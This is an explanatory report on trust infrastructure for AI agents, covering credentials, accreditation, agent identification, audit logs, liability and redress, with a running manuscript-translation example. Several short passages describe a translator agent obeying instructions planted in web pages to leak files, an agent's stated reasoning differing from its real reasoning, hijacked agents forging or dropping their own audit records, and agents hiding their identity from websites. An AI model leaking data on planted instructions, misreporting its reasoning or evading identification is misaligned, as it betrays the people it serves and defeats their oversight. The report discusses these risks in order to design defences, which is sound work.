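A public log of agent credentials would let T's operator discover that somebody else had obtained a credential in T's name. It would help much less against an association that certified incompetent translators, because an incompetent translator won't complain about a credential that says it is competent, as the owner of a web address would about a false certificate. A log could also reveal which agents a publisher runs, unless the entries hid the holders' names.

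Removing an issuer would be harder to enforce among agents than on the web, where a handful of browser makers can protect almost everyone within a few months. Agents run on many toolkits, wallets and cloud services, each of which may have its own list of trusted issuers. If one supplier removed the translators' association and another didn't, P's decision about T would depend on which toolkit the publisher had bought.

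Developers of agents can avoid one weakness of the web's system by limiting what each root can vouch for. P could trust the association only about translation skills, so that hackers who broke into the association couldn't certify a fake bank or publisher. Having several issuers for each kind of claim also helps, so that removing one doesn't cut off everybody it certified. Even then, T could lose a valid credential through no fault of its own, and P should treat that differently from a finding against T.

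### Who is claiming these roles

Most of the many organisations that want a role in oversight write standards and don't decide whom to trust. The US standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards. That month it also published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project to demonstrate the technology was still being planned at that point. The IETF's identity model for agents is also only a draft. The IETF doesn't accredit or remove issuers, and companies are free to ignore its standards.

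A task force at the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group that promotes decentralised identifiers, is developing a framework called KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System). Vouched, a company that sells identity checks, donated the framework in March 2026. DIF's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) sets out three levels of conformance. The first works with identifiers that companies already use, the second adds decentralised identifiers, delegation and revocation, and the third adds permanent audit records. These levels describe what a system can do, and a dishonest operator could meet all three. DIF presents the framework as a way for organisations to check each other's agents without prior arrangement. P could check signatures this way, but would still need to know which issuers to believe.

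After a conference in September 2026, DIF's community manager wrote that "we're so early", even though very large companies were already adopting agents. In *Reflections on AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe 2026*, Caballero (2026) reported this tension throughout the event. The FIDO Alliance's work on agents, which began in April, is also at an early stage.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) already runs a system of accredited issuers. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set up GLEIF in 2014 so that regulators could tell which companies were behind each financial trade. GLEIF accredits organisations that check companies' details and give each company a 20-character code, and a committee of public authorities oversees GLEIF. A newer digital credential lets a company prove that the code is its own and that a particular person may sign for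 it. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF and FIDO among the organisations trying to close the gap between an agent's identity and its authority. If T's operator had such a credential, P could find out which company to hold responsible, but not whether that company keeps information confidential.

Payment networks have more power over individual agents because they can block an agent's payments, and the shops and banks that use them have to follow their rules. At the other extreme, anyone can register an agent on a public blockchain under ERC-8004, and no authority can delete the entry, which is partly why so many entries don't lead to a working agent.

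### Binding law and voluntary guidance

The EU has a binding law on issuers, though it wasn't written for agents. Under this law, the eIDAS regulation, an issuer that wants "qualified" status must pass an audit at least every two years. A national authority supervises the issuer and can withdraw the status. Each member state publishes a list of its qualified issuers, and the other states must recognise them. T's operator could use a certificate from one of these issuers to seal its agreement with the publisher, and P could then be fairly sure which company had made the promise.

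A 2024 revision also requires browsers to recognise qualified website certificates. Browser makers and many security researchers objected that a government could force browsers to keep an issuer they considered unsafe. The final text lets browser makers act against certificates when they have well-founded concerns about a security breach, provided they notify the authorities. The DigiNotar case supports both sides. Browser makers acted within days, while the government still wanted an exemption. The government then audited the company and changed its mind, which shows that public authorities can also correct mistakes.

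China's binding rules rely on registration with the state. A company whose public generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the internet regulator. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules give the regulator power over which services reach the public, but they don't give one agent evidence that another will keep a manuscript confidential.

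Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can do and to keep people accountable for them. NIST's standards are also generally voluntary for private companies. A publisher can make either binding on T's operator by writing it into their contract.

### Four ways to decide who gets in

A registry or marketplace for agents could admit everyone, rely on accredited issuers, let each industry or region choose its own roots of trust, or leave approval to each platform.

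| System | Who gains power | Who is shut out | How errors get corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open registration | Whoever makes the search tools and filters | Nobody at first, though honest newcomers may be hard to find among the fakes | Anyone can post a correction, but the false entry stays |
| Accredited issuers | The issuers and whoever accredits them | Operators that can't afford the fees or lack the documents | The agent appeals to the issuer, or the accreditor removes the issuer |
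| Federated zones | The managers of each zone, especially the large ones | Agents whose zone the others don't recognise | One zone stops recognising another |
| Platform allow-lists | The platform | Rivals, and agents the platform hasn't approved | The agent asks the platform to reconsider, or goes to court |

Accreditors can keep an agent from reaching buyers, and so can whoever makes the filters for an open registry. An accreditor might reject T because its operator lives in the wrong country, or because an established translation firm sits on the committee. Supporters of open registration therefore have a good argument that nobody should need permission to offer a service. But buyers can't examine 90,000 entries, so they use a filter, and its maker decides which agents they see. A seller may find it harder to challenge a ranking than a formal refusal.

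Accreditation works best for claims that somebody can check and others can dispute, such as which company runs T. It also costs money. An annual fee of $2,000 would be minor for a large translation firm but would take most of the roughly $2,600 a year that T earns its operator.

In a federated system, publishers could agree on one set of roots and banks on another, and a mistake in one zone needn't affect the rest. But T may belong to a zone that the publishers don't recognise. If 20 zones each negotiated with every other zone, they would need 190 agreements, each of which would expose one zone to the other's mistakes. A shared hub would require fewer agreements, but somebody would have to oversee it.

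A platform that approves agents itself can see fraud on its own site and cut off the fraudulent agent immediately, but it may also want to keep out competitors. Amazon blocked automated visitors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Amazon already had its own shopping chatbot and was testing a feature that buys products from other companies' websites.

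Accredited issuers seem the best choice for identity if buyers can decide which ones to accept, as companies can with certificate issuers in Chrome. Open registration is adequate for ten-cent purchases, because a bad choice loses little money. Platforms will keep their own lists in any case, so agents need published reasons for a refusal and somebody outside the platform to hear an appeal.

### Whether agents must identify themselves to websites

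A platform can enforce an allow-list of agents only if it can recognise them. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to keep to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself through the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to identify its software. Perplexity, an AI company, declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the shopping assistant in its Comet browser.

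In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and so interfering with Amazon's management of security risks. Amazon sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains the court's reasoning. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity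 accesses them.

The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide, because the court expressly left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court didn't decide whether the answer would change if a developer had more control over its agent. If P ran on an AI company's servers and contacted websites directly, the company might not have the same defence.

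On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, the evening before, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see people's passwords. US courts have therefore not yet settled whether agents must identify themselves, and the answer may depend more on contracts than on the law against hacking.

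Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and respect their decision not to take part. If agents identify themselves, sites can also ask for proof of authority before accepting a large order, and can block one faulty agent without blocking its owner.

EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, regards the assistant as a tool the user operates. On this view, shoppers don't need a shop's permission to use a particular browser, so they shouldn't need it to use an assistant. The appeals court thought a ban "would impair consumer choice". Identification can also reveal private information, because a site may learn which company's assistant a customer uses.

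Under terms like Amazon's, an agent that identifies itself is still barred from customers' accounts, while one that hides may get in unnoticed, which will encourage more agents to hide. A fairer rule would require agents to identify themselves when they log in, buy something or make a promise, but would stop sites from refusing them merely because they are agents. The rule wouldn't need to cover reading public pages, which does much less harm, and sites can usually handle excessive traffic by limiting requests. No US court has adopted such a rule, and the EU's AI Act doesn't contain one. The Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but doesn't require them to inform websites.

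A duty to identify also requires more than a user-agent string, because any program can send any string. The signed web messages described earlier would show which key an agent holds. An IETF working group on web bots is developing a standard way for agents to sign their requests to websites. A site that received a signed request would still need a list of the keys it accepts, so it would have to choose its own roots of trust.

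### What accreditation could certify about behaviour

An accreditor could test T in ways that P can't. For example, it could give T 300 dummy manuscripts and, in the web pages that T consults, plant instructions to leak them. If T leaked none, the test would rule out a leak rate above about 1 per cent under the same conditions, at 95 per cent confidence. That rate is below the 2.5 per cent at which P breaks even on the whole manuscript. The test would also be much better evidence than 20 jobs without a known leak.

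But the test measures only how well T's software resists planted instructions, not what T's operator does with a real manuscript worth $5,000. An accreditor could inspect the operator's servers and its rules for deleting files, but inspections can miss a lot. DigiNotar passed an independent audit every year, yet Prins found an easily guessed password and no antivirus software on the servers he examined. An accreditor could also send T a fake manuscript with unique passages and watch for copies on sale. If none appeared, the operator might still have sold the file privately.

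Test results also become outdated when T changes. Suppose the accreditor takes two weeks to test a version, and T's operator installs a new one every four weeks. The current version then has no result half the time. If the operator updates T every week, it replaces each version before the result arrives.

The accreditor could run a short automatic test after every update and repeat the full test after a major change. The credential should name the model, instructions and tools that the accreditor tested, and become invalid when any of them changes. An attestation could then show P whether T is still running that version. As with tests for a substituted model, some test jobs should look like ordinary orders.

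Accreditors also have a reason to be lenient if the operators they test pay them. ENISA noticed a related problem with web certificates, where users couldn't choose which CAs to rely on, so websites had little reason to pay for a more secure one. If P accepts every accreditor equally, T's operator will probably choose the cheapest or the least demanding. Accreditors should therefore have to publish their test methods, the share of applicants that fail, and any later misconduct by agents they passed. Browser makers used public records of that kind as evidence for removing Entrust. Until accreditors publish them, the publisher should set P to accept a credential about behaviour only if it names the test, the date and the version tested. P should ignore that credential when judging whether T's operator will keep a secret.

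## Tracing harm and obtaining redress

Suppose T passed every check and P sent it the whole manuscript, but six weeks later somebody offers a copy for sale online. The checks may still have been sound, since an agent with a 1 per cent chance of leaking a manuscript will, on average, leak one in a hundred. To recover its $20,000, the publisher has to find out how the text leaked, who is legally responsible and how to make them pay.

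The leak may not have come from T, because the author, the editor and the publisher's own server also had the text, and P may have sent it to someone else. The publisher can narrow this down if it gave each recipient a slightly different copy. With two acceptable wordings in each of ten places, it can make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, distinct versions. If the copy on sale matches T's version, the leak probably began with T or with somebody who got the file through T. But the match doesn't show whether T's operator sold the file, T obeyed a planted instruction, or a thief broke into the server. To find that out, the publisher needs records of what happened after P sent the file.

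### What each party records

An audit record is a tamper-evident entry that shows who did what, on whose authority and when. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common way for agents and services to keep such records. In its example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket with no right to cancel. The traveller's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's agent. Ordinary logs would record the sale but not which of the three agents departed from the request.

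In their design, each party records its own actions. Every message carries a trace number for the whole job and a reference to the event before it, so an investigator can join up records from different companies. In the manuscript case, the four types of record might look like this:

| Event | Type of record | Who makes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee approves the release of the manuscript | Interaction | The publisher's approval software | The request on the screen and the employee's answer |
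| P gains permission to send the file | Authorisation transition | The publisher's authorisation server | P's permissions before and after, and the reason for the change |
| The file server sends the manuscript to T | Action | The file server | The file's hash, the recipient and the time |
| T gives a chapter to a sub-agent | Delegation | T | The sub-agent's permissions and when they expire |

Records made by services are especially useful because they show the request that arrived rather than the agent's account of it. T's log might list a single delivery, to P, while a file-sharing site's log shows an upload from T an hour earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want someone independent of the agent to keep the records. Alternatively, each agent could keep its own records and send copies to the other during the job. P would then already have T's records when the leak was discovered, though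 it would be relying on T's operator to have sent honest ones.

### Hash chains and transparency logs

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

*h(n) = hash(entry n, h(n − 1))*

Suppose T's log has 200 entries and the operator rewrites entry 57, which recorded an upload. The hash of entry 57 changes, and so do the 143 hashes after it. The operator can recalculate all of them in a fraction of a second, so the rewrite can be detected only if somebody else holds one of the original hashes from entry 57 onwards.

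A transparency log can hold that hash, much as public logs hold web certificates, and give T's operator a signed receipt. The log combines its hashes in pairs and repeats the process on the results until a single hash covers every entry. Proving that one entry is among a million takes only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Auditors can compare the final hashes they received to check that the log isn't showing them different histories.

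The receipt proves that a record existed when the operator registered it, but not that the record was true. Kühlewind and Birkholz would use attestation to show which software produced the record. They also want important records to be registered before leaving the system that made them, or as soon as the network allows, to limit the time for tampering.

Even a perfect log contains no evidence of an event that nobody recorded. If T's operator reads the manuscript from the server's memory with the kind of device used in the TEE.fail attack, T's software won't detect it and the hash chain will have no gap. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators in every role who collude.

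Logs are also weak evidence of an agent's reasons. *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, an IETF presentation on a proposed record format, warns that an agent's visible reasoning can differ from the reasoning that produced its actions. T might write that it uploaded a chapter to check some terminology when it was really obeying a planted instruction. The log would be more useful if it also included the web page T had just read. No log of T's work would record a sale in a private chat or show how much the leak hurt the book's launch.

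### The IETF's AUDIT proposal

In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group for these standards. The IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes such sessions as initial discussions of a topic. The main new element would be a common data format for the records, with extensions to existing protocols to carry the trace information. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's history gives no reason. But Flanagan reports that a session took place at IETF 127 in November. The IETF agenda reserved 30 minutes for debate on the group's scope and charter, more than for any other item. The architecture is still an individual draft without the IETF's endorsement.

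One disagreement is over whether the work needs a new group. Thomas Fossati, an engineer at Linaro, saw considerable overlap with four existing groups, including OAuth and WIMSE. Kühlewind and Birkholz reply in their draft that they reuse those groups' standards and add only the links between them. Their answer is reasonable because the publisher's problem is that each company's log covers only its own part of the job.

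A hijacked agent might also forge or drop its own records. Sato (2026), who is promoting a draft for a system to prevent this, recommends in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* that a separate protected program create and sign the records without the agent's or operator's involvement. This would help against a hijacked agent, but an operator that owns the machine might still extract the signing key.

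Kieran Sweeney, a developer, pointed out that many shopping sites don't use OAuth and recognise a returning customer only by a cookie, a small file in the browser. Sweeney wanted the group to explain how to connect chains of authority across such sites. Kuehlewind (2026) answered that building those chains was out of scope, but that the audit design should work with other forms of authorisation.

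The draft charter also leaves out auditing policy, so it wouldn't settle how long T's operator must keep records or who may read them. The publisher should put both in the contract. Shared trace numbers would also make it easier to follow one person's agents from site to site. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the numbers so that only an auditor can read them, or using a different one for each service. They would register only hashes of confidential text, although the registration still reveals that something happened and when.

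### Contracts made by software

If the evidence points to T, the publisher will rely mainly on T's promise to keep the manuscript secret. In the United States, software can make a binding contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind, so P needed evidence that T's operator had authorised T to make promises.

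The word "agent" is misleading here because a human agent can be personally liable, while US agency law generally treats a program as its user's instrument. Canadian and Singaporean decisions have also held the businesses behind the software responsible.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's own chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case didn't involve a deal between two agents.

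*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) did involve contracts between programs. After a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program sold at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known. The programs always gave the same output for the same input, so the programmer's intentions were a good guide to what they did. A programmer's intentions would be a much poorer guide to a promise that T's language model made up during a negotiation.

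Courts have not yet decided whose knowledge counts in that case, whether a promise binds an operator if an outsider obtained it through prompt injection, or how two companies should share a loss that their agents caused together.

### Who pays for the leak

T's operator is the easiest party to hold responsible. If it promised to keep the manuscript secret, the publisher generally has to prove only that the operator broke that promise. If it promised "reasonable care", the publisher also has to prove carelessness, which is hard without T's records.

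The agreement's wording also affects how much the publisher can recover. In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), an English court refused to award a mill's lost profits after a carrier delivered a machine part late, because the carrier hadn't known that the mill would stand idle without it. The publisher should therefore state in the agreement that a leak could cost it $20,000, and check that T's standard terms don't limit damages to the $400 fee. The publisher may also have a copyright claim, which doesn't depend on T's promise, against anyone who sells copies of the book.

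Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the publisher still has to prove its case, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the leak or that nobody could have foreseen it.

The publisher would find it harder to recover its losses from the developer of T's model. It has no contract with the developer, and US product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless, and courts can presume a defect in some technically complex cases. But only individuals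 can claim compensation under the directive, for injury and for damage to private property or data, so it doesn't cover a company's loss from a leaked manuscript. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

The likely result therefore depends on the cause, as does the way to prevent another leak:

| Cause | Who would probably bear the loss | How to prevent a repeat |
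|---|---|---|
| T's operator sold the file | The operator | Restrict the people behind the business, under any name |
| T obeyed a planted instruction | The operator, if it promised secrecy | Suspend credentials for that version until the operator fixes it |
| A cloud employee copied the file | The operator, which may have a claim against the cloud company | Change the host or its physical controls |
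| P sent the file to the wrong address | The publisher, unless P's supplier accepted the risk | Let the file server send only to approved recipients |

### Getting the money back

Even a good legal claim may be worth little. Suppose the publisher can trace half of all leaks, wins 70 per cent of the cases it brings and collects from 70 per cent of the losing parties. On average it recovers 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about a quarter, of its losses before legal costs. Once it has traced a leak, its $20,000 claim is worth $9,800 on average, and a lawsuit in another country could easily cost more than that.

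Quicker remedies mostly cover only the fee. A chargeback reverses a card payment through the customer's bank. Visa generally allows 120 days for disputes over services that never arrived or didn't match their description. The publisher could recover at most $400, and the bank might refuse because T delivered a good translation. A chargeback for an unauthorised payment may also fail if P was tricked into placing the order, because the publisher had authorised P to pay. Blockchain payments usually can't be charged back.

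In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) argue that a payment system is incomplete without a way to resolve disputes. They point out that the payment method determines whom a customer can pursue. Banks and card companies check who their customers are, while a cryptocurrency wallet may not be traceable to any person, business or country. They recommend recording the parties, terms and governing law where neither side can change them, preferably on a blockchain. Fisher runs a blockchain company and McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association, so both could benefit from these proposals. Recording the terms is still sound advice, but P and T don't need a blockchain if each keeps a copy of the signed agreement.

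An escrow contract can name an outside judge, such as Kleros, a blockchain service that selects jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and the others lose part of their deposit. This may work for disputes over a missing chapter, which any juror can check. It is less suitable for disputes over a leak, because the jurors would need to see confidential evidence and because the payments reward them for guessing what other jurors will decide.

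Arbitration can be private, and courts in more than 170 countries can enforce the result under the New York Convention, an international treaty. P and T have to agree to arbitrate, ideally before the job. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing its work. A similar service could quickly decide whether T missed a deadline. But a dispute over a leak may require inspecting T's servers and questioning its staff, so a faster arbitrator wouldn't remove most of the cost.

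### What insurance excludes

Insurance could pay when T's operator can't, but only if the policy covers the cause. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, has offered exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover injury, property damage and certain claims such as defamation. Another standard exclusion removes coverage for claims over the disclosure of confidential information, so the publisher might get nothing even if T's operator is "fully insured".

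A professional liability policy better suits mistakes in T's work. It might pay if T obeyed a planted instruction, unless its own AI exclusions applied. It probably wouldn't pay damages the operator owed for selling the file, because policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing and California law prohibits cover for an insured person's wilful acts.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. One product, developed by Armilla and offered through Lloyd's of London since 2025, covers legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. That might help if an update made T more vulnerable to planted instructions, but perhaps not if T had always been that vulnerable. P should therefore ask for the policy wording, the limit and the excess (the part of a loss the insurer doesn't pay), and ask whether the insurer would pay the publisher directly.

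### Small claims across borders

For small sums, the cost of a dispute matters more than the law. The EU has a simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000, which is mostly written and doesn't require a lawyer. If both companies were in participating EU countries, the publisher could use it to recover the $400 fee, but not the full $20,000. If T's operator were outside the EU, the publisher might have to hire a lawyer in the operator's country whose first bill would be more than the amount recovered.

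A ten-cent purchase is too small to justify its own dispute procedure. A marketplace could instead add a small charge to every sale and refund failed purchases automatically. If 2 per cent of ten-cent purchases fail, the refunds cost an average of 0.2 cents per sale. The marketplace could then combine thousands of losses into one claim against a dishonest seller. It would need to limit refunds per customer, because a buyer's agent could otherwise report every purchase as a failure.

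This approach doesn't extend easily to leaks. If 1 per cent of confidential jobs caused a $20,000 loss, full compensation would add $200 to the cost of every job, half of T's fee. The publisher would still save $300 by choosing T, but a fund that paid for any suspected leak would attract false claims. A lower limit on compensation, such as $2,000, would make the scheme more practical if publishers also withheld their sensitive chapters.

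### Penalising the operator and protecting the accused

Removing T from a registry won't stop an operator that can register a new agent the same day. A sanction has to apply to the people who control the business. Mastercard does something similar with its MATCH list, which names merchants that payment companies have dropped for reasons such as fraud, along with their principal owners. Other payment companies check the list before they accept a merchant, and an entry normally lasts five years.

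A registry of agents could likewise link a proven theft to the operator's company code and its owners, and bar them from confidential work while still letting them translate restaurant menus. If T leaked the file because of a software fault, a five-year ban on the owners would be excessive. Suspending the faulty version would be enough, provided the operator fixed the fault and hadn't concealed it.

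Such a system would also give rivals a reason to make false accusations, which agents could produce in large numbers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 operators leak a manuscript and customers report 80 of them. If 2 per cent of the honest operators are also reported, the registry receives 198 unfounded reports and 80 justified ones. Automatically banning everyone accused would mostly ban innocent operators.

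T's operator should therefore see the accusation and the evidence, have time to answer, and be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. If the evidence suggests that leaks are continuing, the registry could suspend T from confidential jobs in the meantime. The registry also needs to send any correction to everyone who received the accusation, because other registries and agents may have copied it. MATCH is a poor model for appeals, since a merchant generally has to persuade the payment company that added the entry to remove it.

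Rules for online platforms offer some precedents. Under US copyright law, someone whose material a platform removes after a complaint can object. The platform then generally has to restore the material within 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a false complaint can be liable for the damage it causes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. For agents, that suspension should apply to the principal, because a suspended agent could otherwise continue under a new identity.

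### Whether agents should have legal status of their own

All of these remedies assume that a person or firm can be held responsible for the agent. Supporters of separate legal status worry about agents that have no identifiable owner, or whose actions nobody could reasonably have predicted. Companies can already own property, make contracts and be sued in their own names. An agent with the same status could hold money or insurance, and victims could collect from it without having to work out which person was at fault. Similarly, under maritime law a court can in some cases seize and sell a ship to pay a claim even when its owner is hard to reach.

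The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields signed an open letter against the idea. In 2020 the Parliament said instead that AI systems didn't need legal personality. In 2024 Utah passed a law that bars its government and courts from recognising AI as a legal person.

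The main objection is that separate status could protect the operator instead of the victim. Suppose T were a legal person with $1,000 in its account, and its operator secretly sold the manuscript for $5,000. If only T were liable, the publisher would collect at most $1,000 and the operator could start another agent. Courts could hold the operator liable, as they sometimes do with the owners of sham companies, but the publisher would have to prove the operator's connection to T. A minimum deposit of $20,000 would solve this problem for one manuscript, but few small operators could afford it.

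Fisher and McCormack think an agent has no legal existence apart from the people or organisations whose authority it carries. They compare a company's agents to doctors in a hospital. Patients may choose a doctor by experience and reputation, but the hospital remains accountable for the care. Similarly, T could have its own identifier, record and credentials without becoming the only party the publisher can sue. The law could also require insurance for high-risk agents without making them legal persons, just as many countries require car insurance.

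For agents like T, a rule that always holds a person or firm responsible is better. It gives the party that chooses the model and instructions a reason to prevent harm, and victims don't have to rely on whatever money the agent holds. The rule is harder to apply when an agent keeps running after its operator has disappeared. Lawmakers could make whoever put the agent into service responsible until somebody else formally takes over, and require hosting companies to shut it down if nobody does. These measures wouldn't work for an agent that moves between anonymous hosts, but giving that agent legal status wouldn't help much either unless a court could find and seize its assets.
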